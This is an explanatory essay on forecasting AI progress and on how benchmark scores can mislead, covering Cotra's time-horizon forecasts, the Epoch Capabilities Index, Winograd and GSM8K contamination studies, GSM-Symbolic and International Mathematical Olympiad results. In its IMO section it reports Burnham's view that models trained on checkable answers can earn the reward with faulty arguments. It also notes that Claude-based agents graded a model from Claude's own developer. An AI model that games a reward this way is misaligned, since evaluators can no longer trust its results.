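Cotra came third in the survey and made the same kind of mistake. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she reported that she had been too optimistic about every benchmark except FrontierMath and too pessimistic about revenue, which she had predicted would be about $17 billion. She noted that this was the reverse of the conventional wisdom that people underestimate benchmark progress and overestimate how useful AI will be.

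Earlier evidence supported the conventional wisdom. Open Philanthropy (2023) scored forecasts about AI that it had commissioned in 2019 from the forecasting site Metaculus. It found no overall bias on the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023, because forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated other indicators, such as computing power and the number of research papers. But the other indicators were poor measures of AI's effects. One computing question, for instance, concerned a list of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations.

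Revenue is a better measure because it shows that customers are willing to pay, but it can also grow when companies find new customers for abilities their models already have. The AI Digest forecasters overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. They were roughly right about test scores and underestimated revenue.

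A benchmark can also be narrower than its name suggests. RE-Bench is meant to track how well AI can do AI research, but Epoch AI pointed out that its tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, while real research involves parallel projects and millions of lines of code. A model could therefore score above the human reference solution and still be unable to take over a company's research.

### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

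On 14 January 2026, Cotra published forecasts for the end of the year. Her median forecast for the three companies' annualised revenue was $110 billion. She called this a roughly fivefold increase, though from $30.5 billion it is 3.6-fold. She also predicted a time horizon of 24 hours, meaning that the best model would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person 24 hours. The best model when she wrote, Claude Opus 4.5, was at about five hours.

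By 5 March she had concluded that 24 hours was much too low, and she explained why in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). If the horizon starts at five hours and doubles every *d* days, then after a year it will be

$$H = 5 \times 2^{365/d}$$

The answer depends heavily on which past period supplies the doubling time:

| Period | Doubling time | Horizon after one year |
|---|---|---|
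| 2019–2025 | 212 days | 16 hours |
| From 2024 | 118 days | 43 hours |
| 2025 only | about 106 days | 54 hours |

Cotra used a rule of thumb of two doublings a year, which gives 20 hours, and added a little in case progress had sped up. She now thinks she should have used only the previous year's data.

Cotra changed her mind because of Claude Opus 4.6, a model released in February with an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the estimate alone was weak evidence. She gave more weight to the 19 longest tasks, each of which would take a person over eight hours. The model solved 14 of them at least once but was reliable on only four. She then guessed that the true horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of 2026, and doubted that METR, the organisation that runs the test and now employs her, could produce enough long tasks to measure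 it. Her original forecast may therefore turn out too low, and nobody may be able to measure by how much.

Her January forecasts also included ten tasks in five areas. In August she reviewed them on Planned Obsolescence (2026):

| Area | About 80% likely in 2026 | By 13 August | About 20% likely in 2026 | By 13 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
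| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film of festival standard | Not done |
| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text game | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Arguable |

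Cotra's impression was that models were reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but the tally suggests they were on schedule or only slightly ahead. Her probabilities imply that models would do about five of the ten tasks by the end of December. About 60% of the forecast period had passed by 13 August, so at a steady rate they would have done three by then. They had clearly done two, probably done a third and arguably done a fourth. Models were well ahead of schedule in mathematics but still far from doing the wedding task.

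The choice of tasks matters too. Cotra picked hers partly because they were easy to specify, and she acknowledged that this makes them easier for AI systems. The Forecasting Research Institute has a way to avoid this problem in LEAP, its newer expert panel. In the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, its staff described asking respondents to list, for example, the cognitive limitations of AI, then turning the most common answers into forecasting questions for the next round. If models overcome a limitation that experts named in advance, it is harder to claim afterwards that the limitation was never serious.

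### Has progress accelerated?

Progress can beat forecasts without speeding up. If scores rise by ten points every year and forecasters keep expecting five, the results will beat the forecasts every year even though the trend is steady. Progress can also accelerate without beating forecasts, if forecasters expect the acceleration. To measure acceleration, researchers need a scale that lasts longer than a single benchmark, because most benchmarks saturate within a few years.

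The Epoch Capabilities Index is an attempt at such a scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They give each model *m* a capability *C* and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D*, and assume that

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope α controls how quickly the score changes as capability moves away from that point. With a slope of 1, a model of capability 2 would score 50% on a benchmark of difficulty 2, about 88% at difficulty 0 and about 12% at difficulty 4.

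A computer then finds the values that best fit all the known scores. This paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can share a scale even if they never took the same test. If one model took only an easy test and another took only a hard one, the scores of a third model that took both show how much harder the second test is, which makes it possible to compare the first two.

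The published index uses arbitrary units, and on it Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. Using data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best scores had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. This is good evidence that scores began to rise faster, but not that progress is still getting faster, because the scores since September 2024 lie close to a straight line.

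Progress has sped up and surprised forecasters at different times. Steinhardt's forecasters made their large misses in 2022, well before the index sped up. The AI Digest group did fairly well on benchmarks in 2025, when the index was rising at the faster rate. Cotra forecast an index score of 169 for the end of 2026 by extending the recent trend, and Epoch AI's updated line reaches 169.9. Her time-horizon forecast failed because she relied mostly on an older, slower trend.

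Whether a trend counts as accelerating also depends on the scale. Ho and colleagues found that each time capability rose by a fixed amount on their index, the time horizon multiplied by a fixed factor. At the steady rate of improvement they measured, the horizon would grow about 7.6-fold every year, so progress that is linear in index points is exponential in hours.

Combining many benchmarks into an index reduces the effect of a fault in any one of them, but not of a fault that most of them share. Reasoning models learn from tasks whose answers a computer can check, and many benchmarks consist of such tasks. Some of the jump from 6 to 14 points a year may therefore reflect training that suits the tests unusually well. The link with time horizons does not rule this out, because time horizons also come from a set of test tasks.

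Ho and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. A single number cannot show that a model is good at some things and bad at others. Claude models, for example, did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on a benchmark that uses images. Many of the scores came from outside sources that had tested models in different ways. The method probably also overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks, on which few models have yet done well.

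Forecasts of this kind also rest on little independent evidence. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audited public records on 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026 and counted 71 quantitative results, of which 52 came from METR's time-horizon programme. Those 52 results are not independent of one another, because they come from one set of tasks. Costa chose the systems himself, so the proportion describes only his sample.

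Even a new version of the same test can change the apparent pace of progress. METR measured seven systems with both the old and new versions of its time-horizon test. Costa estimated that a doubling on the old version corresponded to a 2.3-fold increase on the new one, so the same models seemed to have improved faster. With so few systems the estimate is imprecise, and the true difference could be very small. He also found only seven systems, not all the same ones, with both a time horizon and a public estimate of the computing power used to train them. That is too few to tell how much of the trend comes from growing computing power, and so whether the trend would continue if that growth slowed.

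## Winograd schemas and school arithmetic: what happens when questions are altered

A forecaster can predict a score correctly without knowing how models will reach it. Researchers can alter the questions to find out how a model gets its answers. If they change only details such as names and numbers, a model that can do the reasoning should score about as well as before. They can also make a question meaningless while leaving in any cues to the answer. The score should then fall to the level of guessing, and if it doesn't, the model is getting some answers from the cues.

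BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 reasoning tasks, contains a cue of this kind. One task is to name the shape that a list of drawing commands produces. Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) point out in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* that the answer is a triangle whenever the list has three line commands, so a model can count commands without working out what they draw. Their harder replacement adds commands that belong to no shape, which makes counting unreliable.

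### Winograd schemas

In 2012 the computer scientist Hector Levesque and two colleagues proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge as an alternative to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Each of the challenge's 273 sentences contains two nouns and a pronoun that could refer to either. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it is too large", "it" refers to the trophy. Replacing "large" with "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase.

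Levesque and his colleagues thought the test required thinking because its questions were worded to avoid statistical associations. Trophies and suitcases can both be large or small, so counting how often the words appear together doesn't help. A reader has to know that an object must be smaller than its container, then work out which of the two is the wrong size. They called the test "Google-proof" and expected that access to a large amount of English text "would likely not help much".

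Programs did badly on Winograd schemas for several years. Starting in 2018, researchers tried replacing the pronoun with each noun and picking the sentence that a language model rated more probable. By 2020, models were close to human performance on Winogrande, a collection of more than 40,000 similar questions written by crowd workers, after training on most of them.

Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, examined one such model, RoBERTa, which answered 89.7% of the original Winograd sentences correctly. A model that ignores the changed word and picks the trophy both times still gets half the answers right, so they gave credit only when the model got both sentences in a pair right. RoBERTa's score fell to 79.4%, compared with 25% for guessing. Those figures imply that it got 28 of 272 sentences wrong, each in a different pair, so in about a fifth of the pairs it chose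 the same noun both times although the answer had changed.

They also tested the model on nonsense versions of the sentences. In one version they deleted both nouns, leaving "doesn't fit into because it is too large", and had the model choose between the two missing nouns. It got 40.4% of the pairs right. In another they kept only the part with the pronoun, "because it is too large", and the model got 33.9%. Some sentences contained unintended associations. In one, a man has broken his ankles and walks with crutches, and the question is whether the ankles or the crutches will be unnecessary in a month. "Unnecessary" goes with crutches regardless of the rest of the sentence. The model also solved the nonsense versions of the trophy sentence, perhaps because that example is famous and the model had memorised it.

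These cues explain only part of the score. If the model solved some pairs from cues and guessed the rest, a score of 40.4% means the cues were enough for about a fifth of the pairs. The model got almost four-fifths right when the sentences were intact.

Elazar and colleagues thought the extra training explained most of the remainder. They tested six models without it by replacing the pronoun with the correct noun and asking whether "large" or "small" fitted better. The best model got 57.6% of the Winograd pairs right, but only 20.8% of the Winogrande pairs, which is below chance. They concluded that models had picked up little common sense from ordinary text and had learned from the thousands of practice questions instead.

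That conclusion does not hold for later models. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow et al., 2025) tested general-purpose models on 195 Winograd sentences without worked examples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got three wrong and OpenAI's o1 got five. Three errors can affect at most three pairs, so giving credit only when both sentences in a pair are answered correctly would barely change the result. Seeing the answers in training may have helped the models, since the sentences have been public for years and GPT-3's training text already included some of them.

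Most of the models failed on one sentence, in which somebody stirs coffee with a pen and regrets it because "it got full of ink". They answered that "it" was the pen rather than the coffee. Pens and ink often appear together in ordinary text, so these models, which got nearly everything else right, seem to have used the very shortcut that Levesque had wanted to rule out.

### Freshly written arithmetic

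GSM8K, which OpenAI released in 2021, has about 8,500 school word problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In one, James writes a 3-page letter to 2 friends twice a week, and the model must find how many pages he writes in a year (624). By 2024 the best models scored about 95%. The questions and answers were public, so many researchers suspected that models had seen them in training.

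Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, commissioned a replacement called GSM1k. People wrote 2,108 problems for it without help from language models (Zhang, Da and colleagues, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024). A second group solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded any problem on which the answers differed. After further checks, they dropped more problems so that the remaining answers would be similar in size to those in GSM8K, which left 1,205 problems.

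The researchers took unusual care to ensure that the new test was no harder than GSM8K. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, against 20% by chance. Fourteen people given 15 minutes for each set solved an average of 4.1 old problems and 4.4 new ones. GPT-2, which was trained before GSM8K existed, did about equally well on both.

Some models scored as much as 8% lower on the new problems. Microsoft's Phi models and most of those from the French company Mistral did worse on them at almost every size. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K questions also tended to have larger drops, which suggests they had partly memorised the test. But the leading models, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. Phi-2 scored 6% lower but still solved over half of the new problems, so it was not relying only on memorised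 answers.

Developers of the leading models may have been more careful to keep test questions out of the training data. Zhang and colleagues doubted that this was the main reason, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap and the company is unlikely to have protected only its largest model. They thought it more likely that a strong enough model learns to solve elementary arithmetic problems whether or not it has seen the test.

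### New names and numbers

Apple's researchers altered existing questions instead of commissioning new ones. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates in which they could vary the names and numbers, and made 50 versions of each. They gave the resulting 5,000 questions to 25 models. They also made longer questions and questions with an irrelevant clause. These are some of their scores, in per cent:

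| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | Two clauses added | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 92.0 | 88.3 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing the names and numbers lowered scores slightly. The Decoder's *Apple AI researchers question OpenAI's claims about o1's reasoning capabilities* reproduces Apple's chart of the drops, which range from 0.3% to 9.2%. Mirzadeh and colleagues still considered the drops serious. They suggested that models try to replicate steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically. They were also struck by how much each model's score varied among the 50 versions of the test. Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores differed by more than 12 points. Mehrdad Farajtabar, a co-author,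 asked whether a schoolchild's mark would vary by about 10% if only the names changed.

A child's marks might well vary as much by chance. Suppose a child has an 80% chance of getting each question right, with mistakes falling at random. The child's marks on tests of 100 questions would have a standard deviation of 4 points, and over 50 tests the best and worst marks would typically differ by about 18 points. The variation that surprised the Apple team is no larger than this.

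The average drop is better evidence, but it depends on a score from only 100 original questions. With 87 right out of 100, the margin of error is about plus or minus 7 points. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025), Desi Ivanova and colleagues objected that Apple's statistical test treated this score as exact. Mirzadeh and colleagues replied in an appendix that they preferred their own assumptions, but accepted that the drops would not be significant under Ivanova's. The fact that 21 of the 25 models did better on the originals than on most of the altered sets adds little support, because all the models answered the same 100 originals. If those happened to be slightly easier, nearly every model would show a drop.

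Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, found that the altered questions contained larger numbers than the originals, which made them slightly harder. They retested 20 of the smaller models and found a significant drop in eight. In four of those, the drop was no longer significant once they allowed for the size of the numbers. Phi-2's drop disappeared when they asked it to write a program and let a computer do the arithmetic, so its difficulty was probably calculation. Gemma2-9B and Mathstral-7B were the only models for which they could find no explanation except patterns learned from training text.

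A drop that is not statistically significant may still be real, and 100 original questions are too few to detect a small drop. GSM1k is stronger evidence for contamination because its makers matched the size of the answers. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2026) also found that three small open models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, still did worse on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K. But new numbers already had little or no effect on the best models of 2024, and faulty scores explain very little of those models' success at school arithmetic.

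### Irrelevant clauses

The last column of the table, which covers questions with an irrelevant clause added, was more surprising. In Apple's best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. GPT-4o's score dropped by about 32 points on questions like this, and even o1-preview's dropped by 15. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same question without the extra clause generally did not help.

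The models may have been using a familiar method where it didn't apply, since a number near the end of a school problem is usually there for a reason. But it is also sensible to read an exam question that way. A person might reasonably wonder whether the question setter mentioned the small kiwis because they were meant to be excluded.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, tried to separate these possibilities by testing GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Apple had not released its questions with irrelevant clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 questions. The models' scores fell on these by almost as much as Apple had reported. GPT-5.5 then judged which clauses were truly irrelevant and kept only 117 questions. For instance, it kept a clause about a discount on purchases of 50 or more for a customer who was buying fewer, but rejected one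 saying that some of a basketball player's three-point shots were later ruled to be two-pointers. On the 117 questions, the models lost between 0 and 2 points, which is too little to distinguish from zero.

This suggests that much of the original drop came from ambiguous questions. It is weaker evidence that newer models have improved, because the version of GPT-4o available when Apple's paper came out also handled the filtered questions well. A language model filtered the clauses, and it may have removed the ones that mislead language models. When a second model did the filtering, it kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, but the drop was still too small to detect. With 117 questions, the margin of error is about 4 points.

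Ambiguity doesn't explain every mistake either. Apple's team asked o1-preview what Liam should pay for school supplies at current prices, and mentioned that prices had been 10% lower the year before. The supplies cost $291, but the model took off 10% and answered $261.90, even though it had written that it was calculating last year's prices.

### Errors in the original questions

Some questions were faulty before anyone altered them. Vendrow and colleagues tested several leading models on samples from fifteen old benchmarks and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. Of 300 GSM8K questions, they removed 26 as badly written and corrected the answer to another. In one faulty question, a farmer has ten stalls in the first sentence and twenty in the second. The researchers probably missed some errors, because they did not inspect questions on which every model agreed with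 the official answer.

Removing the faulty questions roughly halved the average number of mistakes on GSM8K, from 10.1 to 5.2, but eliminated only a tenth of the mistakes on the Winograd sentences. A score of 95% on GSM8K may therefore be close to the highest that a model can legitimately reach, but faulty questions don't explain all the remaining mistakes. On the 274 cleaned questions, o1 still made two mistakes and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made three.

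Faults matter even more when researchers work from templates, because a contradiction in one original question can reappear in all 50 versions. The Apple team reviewed ten versions of each template by hand and rechecked any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly. That would catch a contradiction that stopped every model, but might miss an ambiguity that most models resolved in the expected way.

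### Longer problems and The Illusion of Thinking

Adding clauses tests a different kind of depth, the number of dependent steps. In one of Apple's questions, a 60-minute phone call is charged at $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so it costs $31. The longest version adds a cut to $0.30 after 25 minutes and a 25% discount on bills over $10. The solver must work through three rates and then decide whether the discount applies. It does, and the call costs $18. Gemma2-27b-it's accuracy fell from 88.3% to 63.4% on questions with two extra clauses, while that of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, did not fall on the same questions.

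In June 2025 several of the same researchers took the idea much further in *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues. They tested reasoning models, among them Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on four puzzles that they could make as long as they liked. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With *n* discs, the shortest solution has

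$$2^n - 1$$

moves, so five discs take 31 moves and ten take 1,023. The models had to write out every move. They did well on short puzzles, but beyond a certain length their accuracy collapsed to zero. As they approached that length they also began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had room for longer ones. Telling them the method made little difference. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, cite the paper among several as evidence that high benchmark scores do not necessarily reflect an ability to reason more generally.

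Alex Lawsen answered within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed Anthropic's Claude Opus as a co-author. He argued that the longest answers did not fit within the models' output limit. Some of the river-crossing puzzles were also impossible, because six or more pairs of people cannot all cross under the rules in a boat that holds three, yet the models were marked as failing when they didn't solve them. When he asked models for a program that would print the moves for 15 discs, instead of the moves themselves, they did well.

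The point about unsolvable puzzles is correct, and those results should not count. The output limit explains less, because the models were already failing at ten discs. They could write up to 64,000 tokens (words or parts of words). If each move takes about ten tokens, that is enough for 12 discs (4,095 moves) but not 13 (8,191 moves).

However, scores could collapse at ten discs even if the models could still reason, because a single wrong move spoils the whole answer. A model with a constant 99% chance of getting each move right would solve the five-disc puzzle 73% of the time, the seven-disc puzzle 28% of the time, and the ten-disc puzzle almost never. This doesn't explain why the chains of thought became shorter.

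The programs show that the models knew the method, which is a modest achievement because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming textbooks. Apple had set out to test whether the models could carry out the steps themselves, and writing a program lets them avoid that. In practice, it may not matter whether a model can work through a thousand moves if it can write ten lines of code to do so, but it matters a lot if the puzzle is meant to measure depth in the sense of dependent steps.

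None of the three objections applies to another of Apple's results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river crossing puzzle with three pairs of people, which can be solved in 11. The most likely explanation is that the Tower of Hanoi is far more common in training text. If so, familiarity with the puzzle helped the model more than the extra moves hindered it.

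### What a drop proves

People also stumble over altered questions. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two" although they know it was Noah, and nobody concludes from this that they cannot reason. Farajtabar compared the models with a schoolchild, but his team didn't give the altered questions to any children. Children's answers to the kiwi question, for example, would be worth having.

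In 2020 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues altered Winograd schemas in ways that mostly left the answer unchanged, such as switching the tense or the characters' gender, and tested both people and language models. People were more consistent than the models of the time, which is better evidence of a weakness in the models than a drop in their performance alone would have been. The GSM1k results are convincing for a similar reason, because people who tried both the old and new problems found the new ones no harder.

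Even a drop that is clearly due to memorised answers can be hard to interpret. Suppose that a model has memorised a share *m* of the public questions and solves any others with probability *a*. Its score on the public test is then

$$m + (1-m)\,a$$

and its score on new questions is *a*. A model that scores 56% on the public test and 50% on new questions has memorised 12% of the test. One that scores 95% and 92% has memorised 37.5% of it, although its drop is only half as large, because it would have solved most of those questions anyway. The size of the drop is therefore a poor guide to how much a model has memorised, and a worse one to how well it can do arithmetic. The second model gets 92% of unseen problems right, which is what one would expect of a real but imperfect ability.

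## The International Mathematical Olympiad, 2025 and 2026

Researchers can wait for new questions instead of altering old ones. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is the leading mathematics contest for school pupils, and its organisers set six new problems every year. On each of two days, contestants get four and a half hours to solve three of them. Each problem is worth up to seven points, so the maximum score is 42.

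MATH and GSM8K are graded on the final answer alone, but an IMO contestant has to write a full proof. Expert markers give at most one point for a correct answer without a proof, so a contestant who guessed every answer would score at most 6 points. Leaked answers would therefore not help much, and they are also unlikely.

Wide reading might still help language models. Before the 2025 contest, Greg Burnham noted in *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* (Epoch AI, 2025) that problem setters sometimes draw on research, which models have read and teenagers have not. In the 2025 USAMO, an American contest with the same format, models recognised that one problem was related to Gabriel graphs. The organisers probably did not expect any contestant to notice this, but noticing it wasn't enough for the models to solve the problem.

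### The forecasts and the result

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal by July 2025, and domain experts gave it 8.6%. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, from the same year, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano put the chance of gold by 2025 below 8%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky put it above 16%.

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental language model had scored 35 points, just enough for gold. Both models solved the first five problems and failed the sixth. Five human contestants got full marks (Dawn, 2025).

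OpenAI had three former IMO medallists mark its model's proofs. According to the announcement quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, the model worked without tools or internet access in two 4.5-hour sessions. Google quoted the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, as confirming Google's score, and Google's AI chief, Demis Hassabis, said that IMO coordinators had officially graded and certified the result.

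Some people close to the contest objected to the word "officially". A blog post, *IMO 2025* (2025), called such claims "misrepresentations at best". *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* described company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops, asking coordinators, who mark the contest, to assess proofs on the spot. Marking normally involves confidential schemes and long discussion. These objections are mainly about procedure, though. Outsiders could read the proofs, and Burnham found no logical gap in any of the five solutions.

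Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal without the hardest problem would change his mind less. He expected the hardest problems to remain very difficult for machines, and put the probability of an AI solving one under contest conditions below 4%. He considered medals a noisy measure because a contest might happen to include several problems that suit a computer. One commenter, who had served on the jury of a harder contest, pointed out that this had been true of the 2015 IMO. A specialised program might have scored 35 on it while being far from able to solve problem 6.

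The models got that score ten years later, but the commenter had imagined a program with dedicated solvers for particular kinds of problem. Reaching that score with general language models that write ordinary prose is more impressive.

### Burnham's argument

After the contest Burnham argued in Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) that the problems had given the models little chance to show anything new. He relied on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, which go up to 50 in steps of five. In Chen (2025), *Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)*, 25 is the lowest rating at which team members from top countries might conceivably have trouble. These were the ratings for 2025, with Burnham's assessment of the proofs:

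| Problem | Subject | Rating | How the models did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Solved, with a lot of algebra |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Solved by long calculation |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Solved the way people solve it |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Solved the way people solve it |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Solved the way people solve it |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Wrong answer |

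AI systems had already solved problems rated above 25. In 2024 Google's AlphaProof, a specialised system that writes proofs in a language a computer can check, solved a problem rated 40. By May 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think, a general language model, had solved a USAMO problem rated 30. The 2025 IMO had no problems rated between 25 and 50, so it could not show whether language models had caught up with AlphaProof.

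Before the contest, however, Burnham had given only a 5% chance that a language model would solve problem 3 or 6, which are normally the hard ones, or would produce a creative solution. Models then solved problem 3, and he explained that it had been unusually easy. He had also written beforehand that medals were a "fickle metric" and that the particular problems would matter more, which makes his explanation look less like changing his standard after the result.

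A bigger weakness is that the ratings measure difficulty for people. Problem 1 was the easiest by far, yet none of the publicly available models that independent researchers tested could solve it. It concerns lines that cover a triangular array of points. A person can see that one line must run along a side of the triangle, and that removing it leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind, so only the smallest case needs checking. OpenAI's and Google's models needed paragraphs of algebra for a step that Chen explains in one sentence. Solving Problem 1 was probably a larger advance for a machine without spatial intuition than its rating of 5 suggests.

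Unlike Burnham, OpenAI's Alexander Wei said in his announcement, reproduced in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*, that IMO problems demand "a new level of sustained creative thinking" compared with earlier benchmarks. That may be true of the hardest problems, but the five his model solved are poor evidence for it.

### An obvious method and a missing idea

Problem 3 is about functions *f* that assign a positive whole number to every positive whole number. For every choice of *a* and *b*,

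$$f(a)\ \text{must divide}\ b^a - f(b)^{f(a)}$$

The task is to find the smallest number *c* such that *f(n)* can never be more than *c* times *n*.

The solver can make a lot of progress on this problem by trying values. Setting *a* and *b* both equal to *n* shows that *f(n)* divides *n*ⁿ. Trying prime numbers shows that, unless *f(n)* = *n* for every *n*, *f* must be 1 at every odd prime. In that case, if an odd prime *r* divided some *f(n)*, setting *a* = *n* and *b* = *r* would show that *r* divides *r*ⁿ − 1, which is impossible because *r* divides *r*ⁿ. So *f(n)* has no odd prime factors and must be a power of 2. More work of this kind shows that *f(n)* is at most 4*n*. The function that gives 16 for the number 4, 2 for all other even numbers and 1 for odd numbers reaches that limit, so the answer is 4.

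Problem 6 is easier to understand but much harder to solve. The solver must find the smallest number of non-overlapping rectangular tiles that can be laid on a grid of 2,025 by 2,025 squares so that exactly one square in each row and each column stays uncovered.

The natural guess is to leave a diagonal uncovered and fill both sides of it with strips. That takes 2,024 strips on each side, or 4,048 in all. A 4-by-4 grid is enough to show that this is not the best arrangement. In these two layouts, dots are uncovered squares and each letter is one tile:

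```
Diagonal: 6 tiles     Staggered: 5 tiles

   . A A A               A . B B
   D . B B               A E E .
   D E . C               . E E D
   D E F .               C C . D
```

The saving grows with the size of the grid, and the answer for 2,025 is 2,112, about half the natural guess. The solver has to think of a pattern that the diagonal does not suggest, and then prove that no other arrangement uses fewer tiles. The solver has no equivalent of trying values and seeing what follows. Burnham inferred from the marks that no language model had even found the right number.

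Problem 3 needs a chain of dependent steps, each fairly easy to find, whereas problem 6 also needs a new idea. The models' success on the first five problems therefore fits the easier-task explanation as far as ideas are concerned. Carrying out the steps still took real ability, because each model could submit only one solution per problem and had no program to check a proof written in ordinary language.

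### Right answers and poor proofs

That reliability was new. In March 2025, researchers gave the latest USAMO to language models and had people grade the proofs. No model did well at first. By July, the best publicly available general models could solve two of the six problems.

The same models excelled at contests that require only a final answer. *MathArena* (2025) describes a project that tests models on new competitions as soon as they take place and has covered about 50 models and 162 problems so far. The leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better than 99% of human participants overall, but scored below 40% on the proofs for the 2025 IMO.

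Burnham thought this gap came from training on short, checkable answers, where a model can earn the reward with a faulty argument. On problem 3, for example, a model might try a few functions, notice that none exceeds 4*n*, and answer 4. That would get full credit on MATH but at most one point at the IMO.

The scores overstate the gap. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved problem 3 in one of four attempts and got substantial partial credit on problems 4 and 5, where its errors were relatively minor. For each attempt, it wrote 32 solutions and chose one by comparing them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament. A UCLA professor claimed gold-medal performance from the same model by organising its work better, with no extra training, although nobody had independently verified this. As with MATH in 2022, existing models could apparently do more than their published scores indicated.

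A year later, a gold-level score cost little. The company behind the coding assistant Cline ran eight models on the 2026 problems and had the proofs graded blind. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* reports 30 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash, which anyone can download. That was enough for gold in 2026, when the cutoff was 29, but would not have been in 2025.

### The perfect scores of 2026

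In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote), said that their models had scored 42 out of 42. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026). Companies received the problems after the contestants had sat the exam, and had to submit solutions within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said that the rules forbade human help and that the IMO's organisers graded the solutions.

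Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) also describes both results as officially graded, but the report in The Straits Times attributes the scores to the companies and quotes nobody from the IMO. In 2025, by contrast, Google could quote the IMO's president. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Richard Chen, 2026) reports that Xiaohongshu plans to release its model openly, so outsiders may be able to test it.

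Deedy Das, an investor, reported perfect scores for four more systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI. These scores are weaker evidence because, according to Jurnalul, AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude did the marking, so Claude was in effect marking a model from its own developer. Solutions were also online quickly, which would matter if any of the systems could search the web. Contestants sat the second paper on 16 July, and Evan Chen's *IMO 2026 Solution Notes* (2026) are dated the next day.

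If the perfect scores are right, the models solved the hard problems in the 2026 contest, which answers the part of Burnham's objection that concerned difficulty. The British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026) shows roughly how hard those problems were. Britain came equal eighth out of 117 countries, and one member of its team got full marks. The other five earned a combined one point on problem 3 and four points on problem 6, out of a possible 35 on each. The low boundary for gold, 29 points out of 42, also suggests a harder set than in 2025.

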